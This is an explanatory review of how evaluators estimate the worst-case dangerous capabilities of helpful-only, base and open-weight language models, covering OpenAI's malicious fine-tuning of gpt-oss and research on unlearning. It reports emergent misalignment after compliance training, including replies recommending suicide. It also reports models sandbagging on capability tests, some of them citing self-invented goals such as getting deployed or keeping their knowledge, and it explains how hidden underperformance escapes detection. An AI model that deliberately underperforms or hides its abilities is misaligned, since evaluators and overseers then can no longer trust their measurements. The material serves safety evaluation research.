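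Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder misalignment in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. It gave misaligned replies 7% of the time on 44 questions chosen to elicit them. Their definition of misalignment covered malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not merely wanting more power, so the percentage is not comparable with the results for the Claude and Qwen models. About half of the misaligned replies recommended suicide to someone asking for help with a personal problem. Most of the others were insults or unrequested reckless instructions. The model showed no general malice across the remaining questions.

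OpenAI built this version by filtering safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarding the model for answering every request. This case suggests that a model can become misaligned even without refusal training if the developer also trains it to comply with harmful requests.

Further training can make the problem worse. Fine-tuning the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level, or about 21%. The bad replies were still mostly of the same few types. Evaluators often fine-tune a model on a task to bring out its best performance, and this result suggests they should recheck its other behaviour afterwards.

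Emergent misalignment could push a capability score in either direction. A model that gives reckless advice may lose marks for accuracy, so its score would understate the danger. In a test of unsupervised behavior, such as whether a model exceeds its instructions, the misalignment may make the released version look more dangerous than it is. Testers therefore can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, the way they might for a known refusal rate.

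### Whether the compliance data is to blame

Fine-tuning of almost any kind can disturb a model, so teaching it to comply may not have been the main cause of these defects. To test this, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. This simple method reproduced many of the defects, including misalignment, regret, agreement with delusions and disregard for safety instructions. Misalignment generally increased during training.

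As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning but replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no severe emergent misalignment. This is good evidence that the compliance examples caused the severe misalignment. But the control did not include the reinforcement learning stage, and it can't rule out milder effects.

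Dombrowski and colleagues had found the opposite in Llama models, where retraining on harmless conversations sharply raised compliance. The newer models in this control may have had more robust safety training, or the harmless data may have differed in some important way. OpenAI's result is easier to reconcile with the control, because the helpful-only GPT-4o was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning on harmless data.

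The choice of compliance examples also matters. The researchers trained one Qwen model on harmful answers to the same requests from three different sources, and the amount of emergent misalignment varied with the source. They describe this experiment as cursory and don't identify the cause of the difference. In the online discussion of the study, another researcher reported from a week of similar experiments that plainly written answers caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. If tone has this much influence, two developers could train models that comply equally often but are otherwise very different.

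### Training a consistent character

The researchers tried to fix this by teaching the model what character to have, as well as what to do. They wrote a constitution, a document describing the character of a helpful-only model, and trained models on it in two ways. One version added conversations about the constitution's principles to the compliance training. The other added both those conversations and synthetic documents, which are invented texts based on the constitution.

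Both methods reduced emergent misalignment, regret after complying, and the tendency to help despite a system prompt instruction to refuse. They also reduced censorship in the Qwen models. Compliance with StrongREJECT's requests stayed high, so the improvements did not come from a return to refusing. The researchers had to write some behaviours, such as obeying safety instructions, explicitly into the constitution because the models did not learn them from a general description of helpfulness.

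The training might have hidden the misalignment instead of removing it. To check, the researchers sent the models harmful requests and then asked questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The versions trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned, but remained far less so than other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently. The researchers also measured internal signals associated with emotions while the models answered harmful requests. The signals for guilt and desperation rose but generally stayed weaker than those for positive emotions such as calm, which suggests that the calm wording was not masking strong negative states.

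The models still had some defects. They often agreed with users' delusions, even though their training included material meant to prevent this. They often described themselves as safety-trained when asked which kind of training they had received, and they showed more emergent misalignment when reasoning was switched off. They also showed less sympathy than ordinary assistants when a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up, although an instruction to be compassionate partly restored it.

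The versions trained on synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more often than either the safety-trained models or the other helpful-only ones. Occasionally they did so without any assigned goal, and their reasoning mentioned one they had invented, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge. This is a more serious problem for a capability test than what the researchers saw in Opus 4.5, because nothing in the task called for it. A more coherent helpful-only model may be safer to work with but less useful for estimating the worst case.

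### How evaluators can check

A simple precaution is to record refusals and failures separately, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* does. Reading transcripts can reveal less obvious problems. According to the passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic checked 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one. The grader, Sonnet 4.5, also looked for signs that the model had only considered refusing or giving a deliberately poor answer.

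Such a check limits only the estimated rate of sandbagging that the grader can detect. If the grader finds no cases in *n* randomly chosen transcripts, the true rate of detectable cases is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 transcripts, that limit is 0.3%, but if only 250 of them came from the helpful-only snapshot, the limit for that snapshot is 1.2%. A model that made plausible mistakes without discussing them could sandbag far more often than that without being detected.

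Comparing versions of the model can help, since a helpful-only version that does worse than the released one on harmless tasks has probably lost something in training. Testers can also compare the same model under different conditions. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives models harmless questions with and without a notice that the test measures dangerous capabilities. In the condition with the notice, it counts only questions the model got right without the notice, so a wrong answer can't simply reflect missing knowledge.

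The tester still needs a baseline for ordinary inconsistency. If a model gets each question right 90% of the time, it will miss about 10% of the selected questions on a second attempt even if it is trying. Repeating the test without the notice would show the size of this effect, and only a larger drop with the notice would suggest sandbagging.

The most direct check is to fine-tune the model on the task and see whether it improves. To find out how well this works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model imitated a much weaker one. In their terms, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the capability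 is hidden from testers who don't know such a prompt. The experimenters can then measure

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. One example can't teach a model to program, so the improvement must have come mainly from ability the model already had. Recovery was weaker when the demonstrations were often wrong. This would make it harder to test models that exceed human experts, since nobody could write good enough demonstrations. When good demonstrations were lacking, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, provided that the testers could recognise a good answer and the model's early attempts were not too poor.

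### Later tests of sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and internal measurements, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected one honest model because it did worse than its apparent size suggested. That model was a small assistant to which the first team had added layers that did nothing.

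When the rules allowed training, a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the investigators ran out of time and tested one of them only after the game. One of the two gained about 35 percentage points on hacking challenges, where the password restored only 13. Some honest models also improved by 10 points, so fine-tuning can show what a model is able to do without showing whether it had been holding back. What the model is able to do matters more for a worst-case estimate.

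The same team also trained the models to stop refusing, which bears directly on helpful-only models. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores did not rise, and on most tasks they fell considerably, so a model can comply with every request and still underperform. Earlier experiments had recovered hidden ability this way, but often with training data much closer to the final test. Taylor and colleagues also mention that such training might itself cause hidden underperformance if it removes explicit refusals but leaves other ways of withholding help.

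The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on harmless tasks can recover ability it hides on hazardous ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations in one area unlocked ability in other areas, even those locked with a different password. In the auditing game, this worked for the model that underperformed on many tasks but failed for the one that underperformed only on hacking challenges. A model that withholds help only on weapons would resemble the second model, and training it directly on weapons tasks would require good demonstrations, which would themselves be dangerous to write.

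Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, are more optimistic. They recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by adjusting the models' internal signals as they ran, without changing their weights. An adjustment derived from school science questions also brought out withheld answers to WMDP. But the adjustment did not transfer between models that had learned to underperform in different ways, and the method failed on models with an added defence that disrupts their internal signals.

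Le and colleagues made the adjustment by comparing the model's signals when it was underperforming with its signals when it was not. A real evaluator may have no example of the model doing its best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) raises this problem, noting that an evaluator who knew the password would not need to elicit the hidden ability. It uses a substitute that recovers only part of that ability.

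Researchers trained all of these models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model sandbagging to protect a goal of its own might be harder to unlock, for instance because it could perform well during training and underperform again afterwards. It might also be easier to catch if it had to reason about its plan in writing.

The internal methods also require access to the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that someone with that access can already bring out hidden ability by fine-tuning. An outside tester who can only send requests to a helpful-only model must rely mainly on prompts and transcripts, which worked worst in the auditing game.

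## What further training adds once refusals are gone

Fine-tuning can bring out ability that a model was withholding, but anyone who has the weights can also keep training the model until it can do things it could not do before. Tests of a base or helpful-only model may therefore understate the worst case, even if the model answers every question as well as it can. The size of the gap depends on how much of the ability is already in the weights. Researchers have studied this in base models by letting a model attempt the same problem many times.

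### Many attempts at one problem

Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is about 99%. A tester who ran the same model on the problem only once would almost certainly record a failure.

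An average over many problems can hide large differences between models. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems and a model with a 20% chance on ten of them and no chance on the other ninety both average 2% with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the first averages about 99% and the second only 10%. Even 256 failures on a problem do not prove that the model can't solve it, because by the rule applied to the 1,000 clean transcripts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

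### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers has made models much better at mathematics and programming. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what its base model could already do. If it only improves reliability, sampling the base model enough times shows roughly the limit of what the model could do after this training.

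Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

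The set-up did not favour the base models, which had no worked examples in their prompts and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

They concluded that the training makes good solutions more probable and rarer ones less probable, and that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions. The base model did assign fairly high probability to those solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. The programming and visual experiments started from models that already followed instructions, so those results are evidence about reinforcement learning more than about base models.

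The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Later work has reproduced its main pattern in some cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-weight model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

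Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, which improved its results by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Higher scores alone don't show that a model has gained new abilities, because they can also come from using existing abilities more reliably. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a longer run, in which accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the grading ignored formatting. The paper interprets this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

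Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer an explanation of why ordinary training stalls. In the common form of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a 2% success rate, this happens 85% of the time. It happens almost every time for a problem that the model practically never solves, so training teaches the model little or nothing on the problems where it most needs new ability.

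Cai and colleagues gave their models a stronger model's worked solutions to a small number of problems at the edge of their ability, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this guided version raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The effects of ordinary training varied widely. One model rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on a competition test, while another fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on a broader one.

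Before training, the five models had failed all 256 attempts on a combined 538 problems. After guided training they could solve 226 of these, but the figures imply that they could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept that further training adds ability when it brings in solutions from outside the model.

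### Tasks with many steps

Most of the evidence for the reliability view comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. An attacker would often want an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original model solved 77.

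The trained model correctly answered five questions that the other model missed, and missed one that the other model answered correctly. Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, but the numbers are small. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, which is unsurprising because the training included no mathematics.

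Other studies report larger effects. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of training, a search agent's best score in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. The original model might have caught up if given as many attempts as Yue and colleagues allowed, which was far more than sixteen. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested agents on four tasks and found that the trained ones stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

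Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that training mainly teaches agents to recover from mistakes. When they put the original and trained models in the same ordinary situation, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% on a navigation game. After a deliberate error, it chose the better step about two-thirds of the time on both. It finished the programming task from such an error 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents were allowed only a few steps.

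A calculation shows why recovery matters so much. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected at 20% of steps will finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts, and has only a 0.4% chance of finishing it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the rate to 5%, the model finishes 7.7% of the time on a single attempt. It can now do a task that the original would practically never complete, without having learned any new kind of step.

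On long tasks, the difference between ability and reliability matters little to an attacker. A base model's pass@k may be a fair guide to what the weights can do on short problems, but it can badly understate what they could do on a long project after further training.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if an automated check finds that any of k attempts succeeded. Yue and colleagues say they use it to explore the limits of a model's reasoning, not to assess practical usefulness. A malicious user benefits from 256 attempts only if he can tell which one worked.

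In the example with a 2% success rate, 256 attempts produce about five right answers and 251 wrong ones. A user who picks one at random is no better off than a user who asked once. Choosing the most common answer fails whenever some wrong answer is more common than the right one. A rough test that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass about five right answers and 25 wrong ones, so five in six of the answers that pass would still be wrong.

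The difficulty of checking a model's answer varies greatly by subject. People can test a program by running it, but they may need weeks, materials and skill to find out whether advice on a laboratory procedure is right, and a novice might not understand why an attempt failed. High scores over many attempts are therefore more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology.

Better sampling can partly overcome this obstacle. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that uses extra computation to repeatedly rewrite parts of a single answer, guided by the probability the base model assigns them. On mathematics, programming and science questions, one answer produced this way was nearly as good as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The method needs no answer key, but it relies on the base model assigning higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones, and results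 on standard test questions don't show how often this is true for rare hazardous knowledge.

Further training runs into the same obstacle, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A hacking exercise with a definite goal is easy to score automatically, but for laboratory work someone has to write questions with reliable answers, which usually takes experts. An attacker who doesn't know enough to recognise good advice will also struggle to train a model to give it.

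### How OpenAI played the attacker

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They objected to the usual practice of estimating an open model's harm from how often the released version refuses, because determined attackers would modify that version.

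They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is far more capable than a novice who downloads a modified model, but less capable than a state with its own AI programme.

OpenAI used further reinforcement learning to make several versions of a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b. One, a helpful-only version, refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general ability on benchmarks such as a set of difficult science questions. Removing refusals therefore need not cause the loss of quality that Dombrowski and colleagues saw after retraining, at least for a developer with OpenAI's resources. The other versions had further training in biology or cybersecurity.

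Removing refusals had its clearest effect on a biology test that requires long written answers about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused. Human experts scored about 20%, and the version with further biology training scored higher.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives expert baselines for the other main biology tests. On these, the specially trained model did less well:

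| Biology test | Expert baseline | Model with further biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | About 20% | Above |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

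The model did best when it could answer from written knowledge and worst when it had to work out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI had trained it specifically to find errors in procedures, but it still fell short of the experts. An attacker using similar methods might reach the same limit, although one with more or better data might not.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. The specialist training seems to have added comparatively little. The developer had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues didn't try pretraining the model further on that material, but they acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by doing so.

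They also tested whether more attempts would help in biology. Several copies of the model answered each multiple-choice question independently, and the most common answer was scored, but scores did not improve. This fits the arithmetic above, since voting does not help on questions that most copies get wrong.

### The cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, further training achieved much less. The main test used hacking challenges from public competitions. On the professional-level challenges, the specially trained model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. The specially trained model scored 3 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score.

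Web access rarely helped either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and found something that advanced the task in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that would hurt it in any long task, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing between attempts, but none of these added more than four points.

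In a harder test, models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. None completed any of the five scenarios without help. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether any attempts succeeded when testers supplied hints. According to the model card, the models still failed every scenario, while Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes.

The cybersecurity work also shows how repeated attempts fall short of the simple formula. A model that misunderstands a challenge tends to misunderstand it again, so its attempts are not independent. To allow for this, Wallace and colleagues used

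pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where an α below 1 means that each new attempt adds less than an independent one would. If α were 0.5, for example, 256 attempts would be worth only 16 independent ones. A 2% success rate would then give a pass@256 of about 28% instead of 99%.

Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think this many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group working on its own copy of the software, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate is rough because it extends the curve far beyond the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI ran.

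### The threshold and the comparison with o3

OpenAI tested whether further training could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained versions did not reach High in either field.

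Much of the case depends on comparisons with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology comparison used a helpful-only version of o3. The specially trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test of practical know-how and lower on every other internal biology test. In the model card, o3 also leads on the multiple-choice test, probably because the card uses the release version of gpt-oss and the study used a near-final one. The cybersecurity comparison used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

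Anthropic also argued by comparison with a stronger model for Opus 4.8. The argument has an additional weakness here. OpenAI's o3 had no special training in biology or hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous o3 itself could become. That matters less for a closed model, because users can't retrain it freely. The argument also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, which outsiders couldn't check.

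### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the specially trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss in its own tests.

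Wallace and colleagues admit that they did not give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. They compared the worst version of gpt-oss that they could make with versions of its rivals that nobody had tried to make worse. In simplified form,

true margin = measured margin + ability that OpenAI missed in gpt-oss − what the rival would gain from the same training

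If gpt-oss measures 4 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, OpenAI missed none of gpt-oss's capability, and the same training would add 6 points to DeepSeek's model, then gpt-oss would be 2 points behind once both were trained. Leaving out that training for DeepSeek's model probably doesn't undermine the narrow claim that gpt-oss adds little, since it makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it is. The omission would be misleading only if OpenAI had missed more capability in its own model than DeepSeek's stood to gain.

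The omission is more worrying for the wider question of how dangerous open models already were. If a rival model could gain several points from further training, attackers already had access to more capability than OpenAI's figures suggest. Comparing models also can't show whether any of them is close to a dangerous level, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could eventually take open models past that level.

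The margin is also imprecise, because some of the tests have margins of error several points wide and the browsing set-up for DeepSeek's model added uncertainty. The results also varied by test. Both the original gpt-oss and the trained version were significantly better than the rival open models at finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. An average of four other tests could hide an advantage at one step that matters to an attacker. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* still concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

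### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine its method before the release. One of them was METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of advanced AI systems. METR saw an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight.

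Some of the outside reviewers' advice noticeably improved the tests. OpenAI corrected the test on published laboratory procedures, which had overestimated performance, and reran the models. It also added training data that more closely resembled that test and reported how much refusals had contributed to the failures. By OpenAI's count, the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and it acted on 11 of them.

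METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

The missing criteria matter because the biology results were mixed. In OpenAI's earlier set of four biology tests, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on every test except the one on published laboratory procedures, so METR considered that test especially important to whether a model would count as High. If falling short on it is enough to keep a model below the threshold, the conclusion depends on how well its 108 questions represent the difficulties of real laboratory work. If the criteria are broader, readers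 need to know them to judge how close gpt-oss came.

During METR's review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that these conditions did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the obvious steps to strengthen its method, but not that the model was below a dangerous level.

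### How far each reference bounds the worst case

Every test in this field measures what one method got out of a model. The worst case is the best result from any method that an attacker could use:

worst case = highest score over all the methods within the attacker's reach

A measured score is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do, apart from errors in the test itself. OpenAI notes in its model card that better tools or elicitation could substantially raise the model's cybersecurity results. To claim an upper bound, a developer has to argue that no method within the attacker's reach would do much better than the ones it tried.

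A base model provides the weakest support for that argument. A single attempt can fail to show nearly everything the model can do. Repeated attempts show more of its ability on short problems with checkable answers, but they don't show what training could add on long tasks or through solutions from a stronger model. Base models are still worth testing when their weights are public, because training can also make a model unable to find solutions it could find before. Yue and colleagues' results imply that an attacker who can reliably check answers might sometimes do better with the base model than with its trained successor.

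A helpful-only model includes what the developer's post-training has added, such as practice in using tools. For a closed model, its performance in tests can come close to the worst case that ordinary users could reach, provided it has no leftover refusals or other defects and the testers give it good tools. It is a weaker guide for an open-weight model, or a closed one whose weights might be stolen, because an attacker who has the weights can train the model further. In OpenAI's study, once the model had stopped refusing and could browse, specialist training added little in biology and almost nothing measurable in cybersecurity.

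That finding may not carry over to other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before release, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect more of it to change the model dramatically. A model with lighter post-training could improve much more with further training. Its helpful-only version would then be a poor substitute for a maliciously fine-tuned one, even though the helpful-only version of gpt-oss was an adequate substitute.

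Malicious fine-tuning gives the closest estimate of the three, but only for the attacker the testers imagined. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, with no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not combine gpt-oss with other models. An attacker with a larger budget or better data could go further.

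Other people's harmless work can also raise the limit. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could start from that version without the start-up's money or expertise. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker did not cover this case, although open weights exist partly so that companies can make such improvements.

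For an open-weight model, the estimate also has to hold for as long as people can use the weights. In the rule-out argument for helpful-only models, the elicitation shortfall was a fixed margin for what the testers had missed. For an open-weight model, it also has to include methods that nobody has invented yet. If a model scores 10 points below a threshold and the testers allow 5 points for what they missed, the result rules out the danger on the day of the test. A new tool that adds 6 points would bring the possible gain to 11 and overturn that result, even though the weights haven't changed.

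The results of Cai and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Their models gained ability from solutions written by a stronger model, and the models available as teachers keep improving. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so less wealthy groups will be able to afford a training run that cost millions of dollars in 2025. Developers of both closed and open-weight models can repeat their tests as methods improve. If the results change, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

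## Removing hazardous knowledge instead of training refusals

Refusal training leaves most hazardous knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can use that knowledge. Some developers have therefore tried to produce weights that don't contain it. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose that knowledge, while pretraining data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it.

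### What would count as removal

A safety-trained model can score low because it refuses, so its score is less informative about removal than that of a base or helpful-only model. A developer who claims removal therefore has to show that a version without refusals is weak at the task. If the developer filtered the pretraining data, the natural version to test is the base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse. Testing a helpful-only version then shows whether post-training put any of the knowledge back.

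A model that answers every question might still hold knowledge it no longer uses, so the developer also has to train it further and test it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers make a model unlearn two sets of hazardous facts, retrain it on one set, and test it on the other. If the sets are unrelated, retraining on one can't teach the model the other, so any facts it recovers from the second set must still have been in the weights.

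Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards. If it is then retrained on some of those questions and answers 70% of the rest correctly, it has recovered 40 of the 50 lost points without being taught those answers, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Even a model that knows nothing about a subject can be taught it, so anyone who claims to have removed a capability has to state how much further training the model withstood. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a capability was "truly removed rather than merely suppressed" by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens. They describe this as a limited attacker, and expect that a much larger effort would partly restore the capability even in a model that had never seen the data.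 The *Deep Ignorance* study used 305 million tokens, about 600 times as many, so a model could pass the smaller test and fail the larger one.

A developer also needs an otherwise identical model that kept the hazardous material to show how much the method removed. But a filtered model can score far below the unfiltered version and still be above a dangerous level.

### Unlearning

An unlearning method typically trains the model on two collections of text. One covers the hazardous subject, and training on it makes the model less likely to produce such text or disrupts the model's internal processing of it. The other is ordinary text, and training on it is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

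In 2024, Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark along with an unlearning method, which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Unlearned models did badly on hazardous questions, but the effect was easy to undo. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning such a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. The research behind that result concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites work from the same year that found recovery rates above 88% for the best methods of the time.

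Unlearning lasts longer with newer methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a standard method with an improved one on a model with 7 billion weights. The score for unlearning on WMDP's biology questions falls as the knowledge returns. With the standard method, it dropped from 0.74 to 0.49 after three passes through the retraining data, and to 0.37 with 60 retraining examples. With the improved method, it was still 0.64 after 60 examples.

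If the score is the share of questions the model gets wrong, as the values suggest, then 0.74 is about what guessing would produce. On that reading, the model recovered to 63% correct with the standard method and only 36% with the improved one. That is a real gain in durability, but an attack using 60 examples is very small.

Another recent method reportedly matches the robustness of an earlier tamper-resistant design with far less computation. But the earlier design was not a demanding standard. *Deep Ignorance* decided against using it, partly because other researchers had found that it held up poorly under fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

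The team tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking was about as effective as data filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own business could accidentally remove this protection.

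### Leaving the material out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* gives the most detailed public account of filtering hazardous knowledge out of a language model's training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used base models because they wanted to measure knowledge, which doesn't require assistant training.

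Their filter started with a list of technical terms that an AI model had extracted from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. The strong filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For the weak filter, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored many harmless ones, reducing the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

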